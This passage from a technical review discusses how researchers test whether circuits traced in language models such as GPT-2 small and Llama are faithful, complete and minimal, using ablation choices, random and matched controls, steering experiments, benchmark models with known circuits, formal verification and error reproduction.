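The Matryoshka circuits give some reason for concern because their performance score is 5.6, far above the 1 that would match the full model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored how closely circuits matched the full model on 12 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka attribution totalled 1.0 and JuntaLearner 9.1, against a perfect total of 12. Arora and colleagues train the masks to maximise the logit difference, which rewards leaving out heads that oppose the right answer. A circuit without those heads may produce "Mary" more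 strongly than GPT-2 small does, but it does not show how GPT-2 small produces that answer.

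## Testing a traced circuit by intervention

We test a circuit's faithfulness by running the model with only the circuit, and its completeness by running the model without it. We can also test the labels on the circuit's parts. For example, suppressing a component labelled "Texas" should change the answer to a question about Texas in a predictable way.

### Keeping the circuit or removing it

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* distinguishes four tests by the starting prompt and by which part of the model the researcher patches.

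| Starting prompt | What the researcher patches | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Everything outside the circuit, with corrupted values | The behaviour remains |
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Everything outside the circuit, with clean values | The behaviour stays absent |

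We can test whether a circuit is sufficient by running a clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by restoring the circuit's clean outputs on a corrupted prompt. The second test is easier to pass. Suppose a proposed IOI circuit contains only the name movers. Restoring their clean outputs on a corrupted prompt brings back "Mary", because those outputs already depend on what earlier heads computed. If we instead start from the clean prompt and corrupt everything else, the name movers no longer receive information about which name occurred twice, and the circuit fails the test.

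Removing a circuit shows whether the model depends on it, but not whether the circuit is specific to the task.

### The ablation can reverse the verdict

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with different replacement values. The table compares two of these values, average activations over sentences with three different names and activations from one such sentence. A faithfulness of 1 is ideal.

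| Circuit | Average activations | Activations from one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 |

The Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from 1 with averages but the closest with single sentences, where the manual circuit is the furthest. Activations from one sentence bring specific wrong names into the computation, while an average contains little about any particular name.

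A circuit also has an advantage when the test uses the same ablation as the search that found it. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages when they built the manual circuit, while Edge Pruning replaces them with corrupted activations during training. Zhang and colleagues also chose the size of the Edge Pruning circuit by its faithfulness with corrupted activations.

Researchers must also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges, and at which token positions. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves every connection between the selected heads intact, including those the circuit omits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two used the same method.

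The same dependence affects attribution scores. *FlyHack* (2026) compares the scores with the exact effects of replacing individual connections in a model of fly vision. The scores ranked important connections highly with every baseline tested, but their sizes were meaningful only for the replacement they were designed to estimate.

### Is the circuit better than a random one?

A faithfulness of 0.8 is unimpressive if random circuits of the same size do as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and for three stricter requirements:

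- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should have more effect than removing an irrelevant edge.

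To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change in performance. They repeated this at least 1,000 times per circuit. They counted an edge as necessary unless the test showed that its effect was at or below the 90th percentile of these random effects.

The tests covered two circuits that programmers had built into transformers and four that researchers had found in trained models. One of the six, the induction circuit, continues a repeated sequence.

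| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programmed circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about half of the edges from the Greater-Than circuit left its faithfulness unchanged. For IOI, they could remove about 20%.

The equivalence results need careful interpretation because the test ignores how large the differences are. A circuit that scores 0.01 logits too low on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. A pass also means only that the test found no clear evidence of a difference, a result that is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss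 real differences.

The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits, so even those that fail the strict tests are far from arbitrary. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

In removal tests on IOI and Greater-Than, corrupting the circuit did more damage than corrupting the entire model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern on IOI, but it did not appear when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros. The amount of damage is therefore a poor measure of how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

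### Controls matched on more than size

Comparing a circuit with random components is a weak test when most components have almost no effect. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that adding noise to a circuit's features raised the model's loss by 1.45 to 3.40 at the highest noise level. The same noise in an equal number of random features outside the circuit raised it by at most 0.0058. This confirms that the selected features matter, but features that matter for every image would also pass the test.

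A stricter control draws random components of the same kind from the same layers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies this to Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts with a cue that influences the model's decision. The 24 highest-scoring of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as the matched random components did. When the model explained its decision, the ratio was 2.42, but this result failed a reliability check the researchers had set in advance. The paper warns that a small, high-scoring set can contain components that are important in general, whether or not they carry the cue.

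### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. Arora and colleagues drew a circuit for this question using 23 neurons in six groups, which they picked by hand from the 257 neurons above their threshold.

Arora and colleagues tested a group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. A multiplier of 1 leaves the activations unchanged, 0 removes them, and a negative number reverses their sign.

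| Group | Neurons | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This supports the label better than a loss of accuracy alone would, because the model still answered with a capital and only the state changed.

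But some of the labels are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also picked the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the steering results provide little evidence about the other 234.

In the "state" result, steering those six neurons at the reported strength did not change the model's first choice. This is evidence against treating the group as a step the model needs to reach "Austin".

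But it doesn't show that the neurons have no effect. Steering could lower the probability of "Austin" from 80% to 50% and still leave it as the top answer. The neurons might also have scored highly only because they raise all five leading logits together. Other neurons or attention heads might carry the same information. Or the model might not need the word "state", since "capital" and "Dallas" together are enough to suggest Austin. Comparing the logit of "Austin" with those of its competitors would test the first two explanations, and steering the group together with other components would help test for redundancy.

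The five successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because the paper shows one selected multiplier for each group, and multiplying arbitrary neurons by −4 might change the top answer too. A test of a single "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because it covers 50 questions about different cities. Changing that neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them, as we would expect from its label.

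### The same question with a matched control

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B, using transcoder features instead of neurons. They automatically grouped the features by their responses to several related prompts. For a question about a city in another state, they suppressed the groups for that city, state and capital and amplified the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin. They also tried swapping only some of the three. They counted a swap as successful if the model answered "Austin".

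| Features changed | Successes out of 49 states |
|---|---|
| Automatically labelled groups | 40 |
| Groups labelled by people | 38 |
| Features with the most influence in the graph | At most 6 |
| Random features, same number from each layer | 0 |

Over all 2,450 swaps between two states, the automatic groups succeeded 72.8% of the time. Random features succeeded 0.7% of the time, and high-influence features with the same total influence as the labelled groups succeeded 4.2%. The last comparison shows that a large total influence is not enough to redirect the answer if the features are the wrong ones.

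The comparison may somewhat favour the labelled groups, because the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital for each swap and counted the best one. The high-influence control ignores those categories, so it may have had fewer chances. The default amplification was also 20 times the original activation. An effect at that strength shows the features can produce "Austin", but the model may rely on them less at normal activations. The method was less successful on a task about painters' first names, where it redirected 18.9% of answers.

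### A feature graph that explained very little

Some traced graphs are hard to label. In a LessWrong post, David describes applying the method of Marks and colleagues to individual prompts in GPT-2 small, to try to explain each prediction completely by following the graph backwards from the output.

For five prompts, David looked at the feature with the largest effect on the next token. Only two of the five features matched the model's prediction. One promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other promoted "question" after the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The top feature for "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" promoted code, although the model's most likely next word was "hello".

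Even in the two successful cases, the earlier features did not explain why the model chose that token. In each case, David examined the strongest incoming edge from each of three earlier sublayers. Two of these edges came from features with no clear meaning, and the third came from a feature for casual exclamations. Two of the three source features were the same for both prompts, so they probably do not explain what is distinctive about either prediction.

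David blames the sparse autoencoders, which approximate the model separately at each point. Chaining these local approximations did not produce an explanation, whereas Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders to explain in detail how Claude adds two-digit numbers. David concludes that working circuits probably need approximations that span several layers.

That is plausible, but the project did not run cross-layer transcoders on the same five prompts. Arora and colleagues obtained a partly readable circuit from ordinary neurons, so spanning layers may not be essential. But they chose their neurons by hand, whereas David wanted every step to make sense. The edges in David's graphs could also be causally correct but uninformative. When David removed groups of features with clear meanings, the output changed in sensible ways, so the main failure was in explaining the computation behind those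 changes.

### Similar circuits can behave differently

Researchers often check a new circuit by comparing its components with those of an accepted one. Hanna and colleagues tested how well such overlap predicts faithfulness by running circuits on the tasks of other circuits. One task was to name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, and another was to name a capital's country.

The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it perform other tasks.

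Overlap was still informative on average. Across all pairs of tasks, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. But overlap counts every component equally. Two 100-edge circuits that share 99 edges have an overlap of 0.98, yet if one lacks the edge from the token embedding to the first MLP, it may fail completely while the other works.

### Models with known circuits

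An accepted circuit may itself be wrong. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits. Of these, 85 implement short programs and one implements a simplified version of IOI.

They assign each step of a program to a particular head or MLP, then train the transformer in three ways at once:

1. They train it to give the right outputs.
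2. They replace the activation of an assigned component with its value from another input, and train the output to change exactly as it would in the program.
3. They do the same to components outside the circuit, and penalise any change in the output.

Without the third part, a model can pass the first two while other components still affect its output. The 16 main models were trained until both kinds of replacement gave the right result every time on separate inputs.

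Gupta and colleagues then compared circuit-finding methods on those models and found that ACDC and EAP-IG did well, while plain EAP did poorly. By contrast, Syed and colleagues found that EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks when they used manual circuits as the right answers. Errors in the manual circuits could explain some of the difference, but the models also differ. The training in *InterpBench* discourages backup components because it requires the output to change as the program predicts whenever a step changes. A method that works on those models could still work poorly on GPT-2 small because of its self-repair.

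### Proving that a circuit matches the model

All the tests so far use a finite set of prompts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit matches its model on every input in a region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one. They give the same input to the full model and to a copy containing only the circuit. A verification program calculates a limit on how far apart the two outputs can be anywhere in the region. The circuit passes if this limit is within a chosen tolerance.

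They compared this with an ordinary search that checks only sampled inputs. On four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the ordinary circuits matched the model throughout the region. All the verified circuits did, because the search required it. The verified circuits were slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components instead of 16.5 on the CIFAR-10 dataset, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

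These proofs cover one fixed replacement value for the components outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works for a range of replacement values. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, between 33% and 63% met that standard.

They also show why testing edges one at a time can't establish that a circuit is as small as possible. Suppose the output is the exclusive-or of three nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first node copies input *x* and the other two copy input *y*, so the two copies of *y* cancel and the output is *x*. Removing any single node makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of *y* leaves a correct circuit with one node. The minimality test by Shi and colleagues removes edges one at a time, so it could miss this kind of redundancy.

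The proofs apply to small image networks, and current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models. A proof also shows only that the circuit's outputs match the model's within the chosen tolerance and region, so the labels on the circuit's parts could still be wrong.

### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

A circuit that explains a model should also reproduce its errors. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. They then tested the four IOI circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 correct answers. With mean ablation, the circuits chose the same name as the model this often:

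| Circuit | When the model is right | When the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half, so they usually give the right answer when the model doesn't. Average agreement across all prompts would hide this, because a circuit that was always right would agree with the model on 99.1% of them.

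When the researchers compared errors and correct answers that the model had chosen by equally small margins, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. They matched the margins because the model's errors tend to have small ones, which a small difference between the circuit and the model could reverse. A constant bias towards the right name could also produce this pattern, so they tried shifting the manual circuit's output towards the wrong name. On a separate test set, this raised the share of errors it reproduced only from 14.2% to 20.4%.

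The gap is smaller on some other tasks. On difficult science questions in Gemma 2 2B, a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors. Errors made up 38% of the prompts used to find that circuit, so the gap can't be due to errors being rare there. For Docstring, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced a slightly larger share of errors (69.4%) than of correct answers (65.6%).

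Zhang and colleagues looked for what the manual IOI circuit was missing by searching for attention heads to add at particular token positions, and settled on 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced 17% to 41% of errors, so making the circuit larger explains only part of the improvement.

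Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. In a prompt where Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives "a bone" to someone, GPT-2 small wrongly predicts "Courtney" as the recipient. The researchers replaced the information these heads took from the object word with information from "snack", and the extended circuit then predicted the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. Most of these corrections disappeared when the researchers also held fixed the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The object word therefore seems to cause errors partly by interfering with those heads, although the experiment doesn't show which aspect of its meaning is responsible.
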